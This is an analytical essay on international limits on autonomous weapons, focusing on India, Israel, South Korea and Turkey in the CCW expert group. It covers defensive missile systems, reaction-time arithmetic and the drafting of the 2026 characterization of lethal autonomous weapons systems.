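# How India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey approach limits on autonomy in defensive and swarming weapons

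## Autonomy in weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies and armies have had such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss limits on what they call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey (Türkiye in UN documents) take part in those talks, and all four build or operate weapons that carry out some of these targeting steps by themselves.

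### The critical functions

Diplomats and lawyers call identifying, selecting and engaging a target the "critical functions" of a weapon, to distinguish them from anything else it may do on its own. A drone is not autonomous in this sense merely because it steers its own route, nor is a missile that homes on an aircraft the pilot has already picked out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in much the same way. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also excludes software that only advises a human decision-maker.

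An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile". A profile is a stored, general description of a kind of target, such as the speed and heading of an incoming missile or the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who switches the weapon on may know the profile well, but does not know which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

The definition covers some very old technology. The ICRC applies it to landmines, the rapid-fire guns that protect warships at close range, the systems that protect tanks against rockets, and certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait over an area, find a target and destroy themselves in striking it. None of these has to contain artificial intelligence, and the ICRC notes that air defences generally run on simple rule-based software. A limit that applied only to AI would therefore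 miss most of the autonomous weapons now in service. Basing the limit on the critical functions instead would cover many weapons that nobody thought controversial when they were new.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role in the "loop" from detecting a target to firing at it. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop watches the weapon operate by itself and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is active.

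The Patriot, an American air and missile defence battery that the US Army first fielded in 1984, can illustrate all three. Its radar detects an object and its computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The next steps are to judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target, and then to decide whether to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer helps the crew, but the battery will not fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the human is on the loop. In both modes an operator can abort the missile in flight. The crew can set identification separately, to manual or automatic.

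Patriot has no switch marked "out of the loop", but Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, argues that a badly trained crew turns it into "a de facto fully automated system". Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, in which the computer fought the battle once a person had authorised it. Patriot kept that approach but operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is far more likely.

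Two such mistakes occurred in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radar missile. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had checked the target. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order caused an interceptor to launch at the nonexistent missile. Its seeker then locked onto a US Navy F-18.

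Nobody decided to fire that shot, although a person gave the order that released it. One general described the supervisor's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is one psychologist's account of one system, and the Army changed its procedures and training afterwards. But people are bad at monitoring machines for long periods when the machines are nearly always right, and that problem is not limited to Patriot.

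Short reaction times make it harder for a supervisor to intervene. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), a survey of 28 air defence systems, describes the operator of the French Crotale as on the loop only through a time-limited veto, in a system that reacts in about six seconds. It also lists India as a user of the Russian AK-630M naval gun and South Korea as a user of the Dutch Goalkeeper, both of which can run the whole sequence automatically, though navies may not use them that way. Watts and Bode worked from open sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and warn that the rules under which crews operate are mostly unknown.

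### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its principles recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

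People must carry out these duties, which requires knowing what is about to be hit, and the user of an autonomous weapon does not know this exactly. The ICRC concludes that a commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active. This is manageable when the weapon's target profile fits only missiles, since a missile is a military objective by its nature. A truck or a building becomes one only through its use, which can change within the hour. Strikes on people are even harder to judge in advance, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded between activation and strike. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, and to limit the rest. Existing law contains no such blanket ban, and states disagree about how much of this reasoning is already legally binding.

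Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, counts any violent act against an opponent as an attack, "whether in offence or in defence". A weapon that only fires back is therefore still making attacks, and it is subject to the same rules as an offensive weapon. Its defensive role may change the facts to which a commander applies those rules, because the targets are more likely to be missiles and the sky or sea around them is more likely to be empty of civilians.

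Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. The review is demanding for autonomous weapons because the reviewer has to be able to predict what the weapon will do. In the ICRC's view, a state must also repeat the review if machine learning alters how the weapon selects or engages targets.

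Of the four states, only South Korea has accepted this obligation by treaty. It ratified the protocol in January 1982, according to *Ratification of the Protocols by the Republic of Korea* (1982), a notice in the Red Cross's journal. India has not joined, and an article in The Wire suggests that the main reason may be that the 1977 protocols widened the scope of the law. Turkey has told the UN Secretary-General that it is not a party. Israel is not a party either, but it accepts the provisions it regards as customary law, meaning rules that bind all states through general practice, and disputes others.

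States outside the protocol may still conduct legal reviews. Israel (2016) supported such reviews in a statement to the Geneva talks and described its own, in which a military lawyer may advise even before a project begins. Turkey's position is more guarded. Its delegate said that each state should conduct legal reviews in accordance with its own obligations, according to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript of a September 2026 session. A requirement for such reviews in a Geneva document would restate a duty South Korea already has, while Turkey could read it as adding no new obligation.

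### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Its specific rules are in five attached protocols, on subjects such as incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had fielded such weapons.

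The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that critics often blame this rule for the slow pace of the talks. Defenders of the rule answer that an agreement without the states that make the weapons would restrain very little. Both sides can cite landmines. The CCW restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Most states still thought this too weak, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. The number of victims fell sharply, but some military powers have never given up these mines.

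The body that does the work on autonomous weapons is the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, or GGE. Despite the name it consists of national delegations, with the ICRC, other organisations and campaign groups also in the room. The main dates, for which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives a running record up to 2025, are these:

- 2014–2016: The CCW parties hold three informal meetings of experts.
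- 2016: The convention's Fifth Review Conference sets up the GGE, which first meets in 2017 with India in the chair.
- 2019: The parties endorse 11 guiding principles.
- 2021: The GGE cannot agree on conclusions or recommendations to send to the Sixth Review Conference.
- 2023: The parties instruct the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".
- 2024–2026: The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revises a draft of those elements, the "rolling text", through successive sessions. In September 2026 the group adopts its final report by consensus, including a working description, or characterization, of LAWS.
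- November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, an outcome that JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) traces to American and Russian opposition.

The 2019 principles are the group's best-known product. They affirm that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should assess risks and build in safeguards during design and testing. The last principle added is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use complies with the law. The principles are not binding and do not define the weapons they cover, so all four states could accept them without withdrawing any weapons from service.

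For years the main obstacle was the lack of an agreed definition of LAWS. The Carnegie Endowment compares several that governments proposed, and they differ on whether they would cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode. In 2021 Argentina and ten other countries proposed covering any weapon that identifies and engages targets in response to its surroundings without human intervention, which would include the Patriot. China's 2018 definition covered only fully autonomous weapons that nobody could stop once deployed, which would exclude the Patriot because its crew can halt an engagement. In 2022 Russia described LAWS as future weapons that did not yet exist on the battlefield, which would exclude every weapon already in service.

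The mandate for 2024 to 2026 covered only "elements of an instrument", which could feed into a treaty, a political declaration or nothing at all. That ambiguity made consensus possible. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) had listed the options, from a legally binding instrument to no new measures, and recommended further work. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) was more specific, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for a human assessment of legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. It left open how much control a given context requires. The US military's long-standing requirement of "positive human control" had left the same question open, and Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term.

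### Four states on both sides of the table

Commentary on the talks tends to concentrate on the United States, Russia and China, or on the many smaller states that want a treaty and have no such weapons to give up. India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey belong to neither group. States in that position are usually called "middle powers", a loose label for states that cannot set the terms of world politics but have enough military, economic or diplomatic weight to affect them. Some scholars define middle powers by their resources, while others reserve the label for states that work through coalitions and international institutions.

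South Korea and Turkey count as middle powers on either test. Both belong to MIKTA, a consultative group with Mexico, Indonesia and Australia that observers commonly describe as a club of middle powers. India fits the label badly because it has the world's largest population, nuclear weapons and a government that aims at great-power rank. Israel also fits badly. It has about ten million people but a disproportionately large military and arms industry, and it seldom builds coalitions at the UN. The label is still useful for describing what the four have in common in the Geneva talks, where any of them can block an agreement but none can secure one alone.

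Limits could also affect these four countries' own weapons. The Carnegie Endowment lists Israel, South Korea and Turkey among countries reportedly investing in autonomous weapons, and calls their development a crucial military priority for India. Its two Indian examples, a countermeasure dispenser and an artillery towing system, are weak evidence because neither obviously selects and engages a target. The naval gun in Watts and Bode's catalogue is better evidence.

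All four countries are active in the group and took part in its 2022 session. India has also chaired it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two working papers from 2025, one by India and one that South Korea co-sponsored, and a 2026 paper by Turkey.

Each of the four states has or wants weapons that perform the critical functions, and each helps to write the text meant to limit them. They may take part because the consensus rule lets any one of them block an agreement, and attending takes little effort. This doesn't explain the positions they argue for, or why four states with similar interests would accept different terms.

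Autonomous weapons have so far mostly fired at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, often from fixed positions and under an operator's supervision. These conditions come from how armed forces have chosen to use the weapons, and the ICRC already sees them loosening with the spread of loitering munitions and of swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. If the word "defensive" guaranteed these conditions, a state could keep its missile shields and sincerely support limits on all other autonomous weapons, but a weapon's owner can still call it defensive when none of them hold.

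## The case for letting defensive weapons fire on their own

Even people who want a treaty on autonomous weapons tend to object less to missile defences. The Dutch peace organisation PAX campaigns for such a treaty, but its *Increasing Complexity* (2023) acknowledges that early air defences such as the Goalkeeper and Phalanx guns raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, likewise describes most older sensor-triggered weapons as "defensive".

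Spelled out, the argument for letting such weapons fire without a human decision on each shot goes like this:

1. Attacks arrive faster than a person can decide on each shot.
2. The weapon fires at objects, such as missiles, and not at people.
3. It acts in a known place for a limited time.
4. The attacker chose to start the engagement.
5. The risk of breaking IHL is therefore low, and automatic fire saves lives that a slower decision would lose.

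The speed of an attack is the only reason to remove the human decision. The target, the place and the attacker's choice are reasons to think that removing it is safe. Speed alone does not justify letting a weapon fire on its own, because a very fast attack can still come through airspace crowded with airliners.

### How many seconds there are

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until late in its flight. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly

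R = √(2kRₑh₁) + √(2kRₑh₂)

where h₁ is the height of the antenna, h₂ the height of the missile and Rₑ the earth's radius, 6,371 km. The factor k is usually 4/3, because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection*, a technical reference page, works the sum for an antenna at 30 metres and a missile at 5 metres: 22.6 km plus 9.2 km, or 31.8 km.

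A missile at Mach 1 covers 3.43 km during a ten-second reaction time, according to Boord and Hoffman's textbook *Missile Defense Problem*. If the ship needs ten seconds to launch an interceptor after detecting a Mach 3 missile, the missile is 21.5 km away when the interceptor leaves. An interceptor averaging Mach 2 closes on it at about 1,715 metres a second and meets it 12.5 seconds later, 8.6 km from the ship. The last column of the table adds 15 seconds for a person to look at the screen and approve the shot.

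| Missile speed | Time from horizon to ship | Intercept distance, automatic | Intercept distance, with 15 seconds for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 1 | 93 s | 18.9 km | 15.5 km |
| Mach 2 | 46 s | 12.5 km | 7.3 km |
| Mach 3 | 31 s | 8.6 km | 2.4 km |

Waiting for human approval makes little difference against a single Mach 1 missile, but a Mach 3 missile covers most of the available distance in that time. If the interceptor then misses at 2.4 km, the ship has about two seconds left. A gun that opens fire at 2 km has under six seconds against the slower missile and under two against the faster one, so nobody can usefully approve each burst.

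These assumptions favor the defender. Ousborne points out in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 American naval engineering article, that radar clutter near land shortens detection range and that attackers can time several missiles to arrive together. If clutter halves the detection range, a Mach 3 missile arrives 15 seconds after detection, and the ten-second reaction time takes up two-thirds of that.

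The case is more mixed for rockets fired at towns. In The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*, Israeli officer Levi Itach describes the timing of a Grad rocket with a 40 km range. The rocket flies for two minutes, averaging about 330 metres a second over the ground. Itach's soldiers receive notice of the launch after five seconds, and further radars narrow the target area five seconds later, which leaves 110 seconds. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach the rocket, a person still has 90 seconds to decide whether to fire, which is plenty of time.

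If twenty such rockets arrive at once, one operator taking five seconds per decision needs 100 seconds but has only 90. Large drone raids pose the same problem on a bigger scale. Machines handle large numbers of targets better than people do. Watts reports in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament that the Phalanx can track up to six targets at once. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that the Russian S-400 air defence system can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36.

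Distance matters as much as numbers. A rocket that flies 5 km at the Grad's average speed lands in 15 seconds. The two radar reports take ten of those seconds, leaving five for someone to decide and for the interceptor to reach the rocket. According to SIPRI, the British Rapier missile needs six seconds from detection to launch, not counting its flight time.

Israel's siren times, the best-known figures in this debate, understate how long an air-defence crew has to act, because a siren sounds some time after radar detects the launch. The Embassy of Israel's *15 secondes to take cover* lists about 15 seconds of warning for communities beside Gaza and 90 for central Israel. Old instructions published by Israel National News allow 15 seconds within 10 km of Gaza and 30 seconds between 10 and 20 km. In Itach's example, civilians get 45 seconds of a two-minute flight because the army waits in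 order to warn fewer people. For launches from Lebanon, a later report by Israel National News puts the gap between detection and siren at 15 to 90 seconds, which the crew has in addition to the civilian warning time.

The speed argument is therefore sound for supersonic missiles, rockets fired from a few kilometres away, and salvoes, but weak for a single rocket fired from 40 km. It supports an automatic mode that a commander switches on when the threat requires it, but not general permission for the weapon to fire on its own.

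Automatic fire also leaves people many decisions, but they make them earlier. Ousborne wanted operators to manage their weapons through rules set beforehand, because they could not react to each threat in real time. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, likewise holds that people make the decisions that render a strike lawful when they program the weapon and choose when to activate it. The ICRC agrees about the timing, holding that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation because that is the last moment a person can assess it. The dispute is over how much a commander can know at that moment.

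### Objects, places and the attacker's choice

According to SIPRI, air defences generally identify a threat by its trajectory and velocity. This works very well for a missile flying towards a warship at Mach 3, five metres above the sea, because no civilian aircraft flies like that. It works less well for slower, higher targets, which look more like passenger aircraft. The phrase "objects, not people" is also imprecise, because many air defences can engage piloted aircraft, such as fighter jets, as well as missiles.

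Confining an autonomous weapon to a known place helps if the place is small. A close-in gun protects the few kilometres around a ship, but the S-400 can reportedly hit targets up to 250 km away. That range covers about 196,000 square kilometres, and its operators may not know everything that is flying there. A time limit is even harder to meet. A ship's crew can switch to automatic for the ten minutes in which they expect an attack, but a battery that guards a city against surprise attack has to be ready all year.

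The attacker's choice matters morally. People who launch a rocket at a town have little basis for objecting that a machine shot it down, and no one on the ground had time to ask them to stop. This reasoning doesn't apply when a radar error makes something harmless look like an attack, because the person fired on made no such choice.

### Four places to draw the line

Three invented cases can test the possible dividing lines. In the first, an air-defence battery outside a city is in automatic mode when an airliner with a broken transponder descends towards it. In the second, an automatic gun on a border fence fires at anyone who crosses, and a farmer crosses at night to look for a goat. In the third, an air force sends a drone over enemy territory to find and destroy radars so that its own pilots can fly past safely. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) built much fuller scenarios of this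 kind for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, and deliberately gave no legal answers.

The table shows whether each line would count the strike as defensive.

| Line drawn by | Battery and airliner | Gun and farmer | Radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the design | Yes | Yes | If its owner says so |
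| Type of target | Yes if any object qualifies; no if only munitions do | No | Yes if any object qualifies; no if only munitions do |
| Place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who started the engagement | No | No | Disputed |

**Purpose** is the easiest criterion to write down and the least useful. Hardly any weapon fails it, because armed forces buy nearly all of them to protect something. The air force can truthfully say that the drone protects its pilots. The battery that protects a city and the gun that protects a border still meet the criterion when they kill the wrong people. Israel's attempt to get a purpose-based definition into the Geneva text is part of the negotiating record.

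A limit based on **type of target** works better. It rules out the border gun, which targets people. Its effect on the other two cases depends on how narrowly a state defines the permitted targets. If the limit allows any object, the weapon may fire on both the airliner and the radar. Allowing only incoming munitions would protect both, but it would also rule out every air defence that engages piloted aircraft automatically, which few air forces would welcome. A major advantage of this limit is that an engineer can build it into the weapon and an inspector can test it.

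**Place** separates the drone from the other two cases but gives the wrong answer for the farmer, who dies exactly where the gun's owner expected to use it. A warship is harder to judge by place because its defended zone moves with it. Ousborne describes coastal waters as full of airliners and merchant ships, so a ship that defends itself there does so in an area that others use. On land, a state may well want to put automatic guns on a border that its neighbour disputes.

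**Who started the engagement** is the criterion closest to what most people mean by defence. The airliner's passengers and the farmer started nothing, so shooting them is wrong on any account. But this can only be judged afterwards. A weapon cannot detect an attack directly, so its designers have to choose some combination of speed, heading, heat and radio emissions to stand in for one. That works very well for missiles but is almost useless for a person walking across a line, so in practice the designer again has to rely on the type of target. The parties may also disagree about who started it. A pilot may think the engagement began when the radar's beam started tracking the aircraft, while the radar's crew may think it began when foreign aircraft crossed the border.

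Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that one strict standard of human control can suit everything from weapons that hunt for targets in populated areas to defences against incoming rockets. They think milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems, and also for other weapons in very limited environments. If a weapon can qualify for milder control because its surroundings are empty, then whether it is defensive has little to do with how much control it needs.

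### Self-defence as a reason for war

A state's right to self-defence under the UN Charter is separate from whether a weapon is defensive. Article 51 preserves the right to use force "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers use it to judge whether a state may fight at all. An invading army that protects its tanks with automatic interceptors is using defensive weapons in an illegal war, while the invaded country can fight a lawful war with offensive weapons, such as missiles aimed at the invader's airfields. IHL binds both sides equally.

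Kleczkowska writes that a state may use force in self-defence only if it has no other way to halt the attack, responds promptly, aims to stop the attack, and keeps its response reasonable in scale. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had responded disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft after a mine laid by an unidentified party damaged one American warship.

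An interceptor meets these conditions about as easily as any weapon can. An attack begins when somebody launches the missile, before it lands, and intercepting it is the most limited defence a state can mount. Kleczkowska calls the legality of such weapons "indisputable". This is convincing as a finding about Article 51, but it doesn't settle whether a particular interception complies with IHL, and she cites the same court's view that lawful self-defence must also satisfy that law.

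Kleczkowska draws the opposite conclusion about striking first, which she thinks a human would have to authorise. Lawyers disagree on whether a state may ever use force against an attack that is only imminent. Even if it may, a programmer would have to specify in advance what counts as a threat, what data would prove it, and what scale of response would be proportionate when there is no attack to measure it against. She doesn't believe anyone can do this.

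During a war, sending a radar-hunting drone is one operation among many, but when two countries are at peace and tense, the first radar it destroys may start a war. The government that sent the drone will have to justify a first strike whose exact time and target it did not choose. It could not claim self-defence merely because the drone was protecting its aircraft. It would also need to show that there had been an armed attack, or at least that one was imminent.

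### Objections to the argument

Hardware built for defence can also be used to attack. The Phalanx on a warship can also engage fast boats, while the land version, Centurion, can engage only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target on land. Supporters of defensive autonomy can cite this as a success, because the designers limited the weapon to suit its surroundings. But the limit depends on how the weapon is configured. If the limit is set in software, the owner can change it and foreign observers cannot see it from outside, so they have to rely on the owner's word.

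**Falling debris harms people.** Israel's Home Front Command tells people to stay in shelter for ten minutes after an interception because fragments take time to come down, as Ynetnews' *Why we wait 10 minutes after rocket sirens* explains. Ousborne warns that very close intercepts can also shower a defending ship with wreckage. The usual argument for intercepting anyway, that the rocket would otherwise have landed with its warhead intact, is good if the rocket is heading for a block of flats but bad if it is heading for a field. Automatic fire may reduce the danger to ships, since the 15-second approval in the table above brings a Mach 3 intercept more than 6 km closer to the ship. But a commander must still count foreseeable debris when judging proportionality, before switching the system on. The debris may also fall on people in a third country that gains nothing from the interception.

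**A strong shield can make starting a fight less risky** for a government that expects to stop most of the retaliation. Supporters of such shields answer that they also give leaders more time, because leaders whose cities are protected are under less pressure to invade the place the rockets come from. Both effects are plausible, and the balance probably differs from one conflict to the next. Neither effect requires autonomy, since a shield with a person approving every shot would have them too. But if the shield can stop a large salvo only because it fires automatically, supporters who credit automatic fire with saving lives must also accept that it contributes to these strategic effects.

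In a narrower legal objection, the ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take feasible precautions, even when the weapon is too fast for anyone to interrupt. If another weapon would leave time to step in and spare civilians, the commander may have to use that one instead. Commanders seldom have another option against a missile seconds from impact, but they often do against a building, a parked truck or a radar. The speed argument therefore does not extend to attacks on targets that are not themselves about to strike.

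### The ICRC's tests

The ICRC's proposed rules do not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. Its ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover weapons that keep learning after activation, as well as some swarms, whose members can together behave in ways that nobody programmed into any one of them. A second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could strike only military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians are present. Their use would also be limited in duration, area and number of strikes, and a person would have to be able to intervene where feasible.

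The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for two of these tests. One paragraph would ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict use to military objectives by nature, a provision that had been dropped from the chair's draft. The paper also raises the concern that police and other security forces might adopt anti-personnel systems for use outside warfare once armies had them.

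Under these tests the border gun is unlawful, whether the person crossing the fence is a farmer or a soldier. The battery may operate only if its target profile or its airspace excludes airliners. The ICRC regards activating a weapon against troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, and an airliner raises the same problem. The radar-hunting drone could pass, even though it flies into enemy territory rather than guarding a border. A military radar is a military objective by nature, and the ICRC's discussion of proportionality includes loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The drone would still need tight limits on where and how long it searches.

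These tests can misidentify civilian drones as weapons. A radar profile that fits a hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade will also fit the same model carrying a journalist's camera. Defences against small drones must therefore accept that risk, add better sensors, or keep a person in the loop.

Read literally, the requirement that civilians be absent would rule out automatic missile defence over cities, where it saves the most lives. The ICRC's reasoning concerns civilians within reach of the weapon's effects, so one could argue that an interception high above a city complies if no civilian aircraft are nearby and the risk from debris is tolerable. A state with cities to protect would want this interpretation written into a treaty before signing it.

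## What the Geneva text says about defensive systems

The set of elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 is the closest thing to a treaty text so far, and it does not exempt a weapon for being defensive. Its characterization, or working description, of LAWS is based on what a weapon can do, and a missile shield that fires on its own fits that description. The chair kept rewriting the characterization for almost two years, and at several points slightly different wording would have excluded missile defences, or nearly every autonomous weapon already in service.

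### The drafts up to December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, built the rolling text from proposals that states made in the first session of 2024. He described its history to a planning meeting in September 2026, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an unofficial, machine-generated transcript of that meeting. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, lists versions of the text in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), and the earliest one there dates from 26 November 2024.

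In den Bosch divided the text into boxes, with the characterization in Box I. He updated that box in March 2025 and the whole text in May. In September he revised Box I again, suggested more changes the next day, and circulated further thoughts on the critical functions the day after. By then 42 states thought the text was good enough to start negotiating from, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

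In the 18 December 2025 version of its text, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) characterized a LAWS as an integrated set of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Three lettered clauses follow this characterization.

The December wording covers weapons based on what they "can" do. Some delegations, including Israel's, preferred wording about what a weapon was designed for. If a navy buys a gun that can run the whole sequence by itself, the December wording covers it even if the crew always presses the button. Under a design test, the navy could argue that it had bought a supervised gun with an automatic mode for emergencies.

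The phrase "without intervention" matters almost as much. The crew of a Patriot battery in automatic mode can halt an engagement, but if nobody does, the battery has fired without intervention. China's 2018 wording would have excluded the Patriot on this point.

Under clause A, a weapon remains a LAWS even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. An air-defence officer could reasonably say that the crew chose the targets when it entered a speed, a height and a heading, and that the machine merely carried out the choice. The officer may be right about who bears responsibility, but setting parameters is not enough to take the weapon out of the category.

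Under clause B, a weapon could count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if people used it only "to damage or destroy objects". The clause therefore included guns that shoot down missiles, although these normally kill nobody and their owners might argue that they aren't "lethal".

Clause C made the whole description provisional and allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", without naming any. Missile shields and landmines were obvious candidates, and the CCW already has separate rules for landmines. Anyone who wanted an exemption for defensive systems could accept the December text without giving up the chance of getting one later.

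### Paragraph 25

In 2026 the characterization became paragraph 25 of the group's draft final report, and it stayed unsettled almost to the end. In den Bosch recounted the drafting on 31 August, at the opening of the last session, according to another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had issued a new rolling text on 5 June, put it into a draft report on 7 July and sent out additional suggestions on 11 August. Delegations argued over paragraph 25 informally on 14 August. UNODA also lists a paper from 31 August with his suggestions on that paragraph alone. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, he asked delegates to leave the paragraph alone because he was "still doing some thinking on that", according to the United Nations transcript for that day.

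On Friday, before the group adopted the paragraph, he read into the record the understandings he said the group had worked from. He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including how the weapon engages its target, and that the system's design purpose and primary function make no difference. The group had discussed proposals based on those two criteria but had not adopted them, he said, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting.

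So a state cannot take a weapon out of the category by calling it defensive. A naval gun bought to protect ships and a loitering munition bought to destroy radars both belong to the category if they can find, choose and attack targets on their own.

In den Bosch read out the characterization some hours before adoption, so it could still have changed. He then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official date of adoption is Friday 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the agreement on Saturday. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, paraphrases the adopted characterization, and the paraphrase fits what he had read out. It covers a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention,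 and that can cause death. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing.

The phrase "can cause death" would exempt hardly any missile defences in practice, because almost all of them can kill. An interceptor that can destroy a missile can also destroy an airliner, and a close-in gun fires live ammunition whatever its target. On whether the phrase creates a new exemption, the chair said that subparagraph B, which concerns effects, belongs with the opening sentence, and that using any system with the listed capability brings that system within the characterization.

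Capability is harder to determine when it depends on software. If an army disables its battery's automatic mode, the hardware stays the same, and a technician might restore the mode in an afternoon. The chair did not address whether such a battery is still capable of firing alone. An owner who wanted to keep a weapon out of the category could point to the disabled mode.

The chair's understanding also has limited force because it is a statement in a meeting and not part of the paragraph. When he invited comments, only Turkey's delegate spoke, mostly about other paragraphs, but also to record that paragraph 25 is descriptive and that subparagraph C leaves room for future understandings. A state could use that room to reopen the question even without December's phrase about excluding types of systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog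 of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" That is a fair question, since silence late on a Friday is weak evidence that 128 states understand a sentence in the same way.

### Specific groups and classes of targets

The exception for targets that people have chosen could have covered every autonomous weapon, because a person has in some sense chosen what each one fires at, even if the choice was only "missiles". Delegations therefore asked the chair what "specific group of targets" meant.

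He said it means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they instead specify a category or class, and the system works out which objects in it to identify, select and engage, the weapon remains a LAWS.

When a missile-defence battery's radar shows eight incoming missiles, an operator may judge them hostile and order the battery to engage those eight now. A person has then chosen the specific group of targets and the moment of attack, even if the computer decides which interceptor goes to which missile. On the chair's reading, this engagement falls outside the characterization.

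Now suppose the crew has switched the battery to automatic and gone back to watching the screen. The battery will fire at anything that matches its profile for an incoming missile. People chose this class of target, but the battery selects the eight individual missiles, which may not have been launched when the crew flipped the switch. The battery is therefore a LAWS, even though the crew can abort and every target is a missile on its way to a city.

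The attacks that justify automatic fire leave the least time to use the exception. If checking each track takes five seconds, an operator needs 40 seconds to check eight missiles, which is longer than a ship has when they are skimming the waves at Mach 2. The operator could save time by drawing a box around all eight on the screen. An order to engage the objects now in the box would still cover a specific group, but an order to engage whatever enters it would describe a class, and would include a business jet that flew into the box.

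The distinction is harder to apply when a commander has advance warning. If intelligence reports that an enemy battery will launch twenty rockets at dawn, and the commander switches the system to automatic at 5 a.m. to meet them, the commander has a particular attack in mind. But the system will determine which objects in the sky belong to that attack, so the case counts as targeting a class of objects. A government that strongly wanted the exception would surely dispute this.

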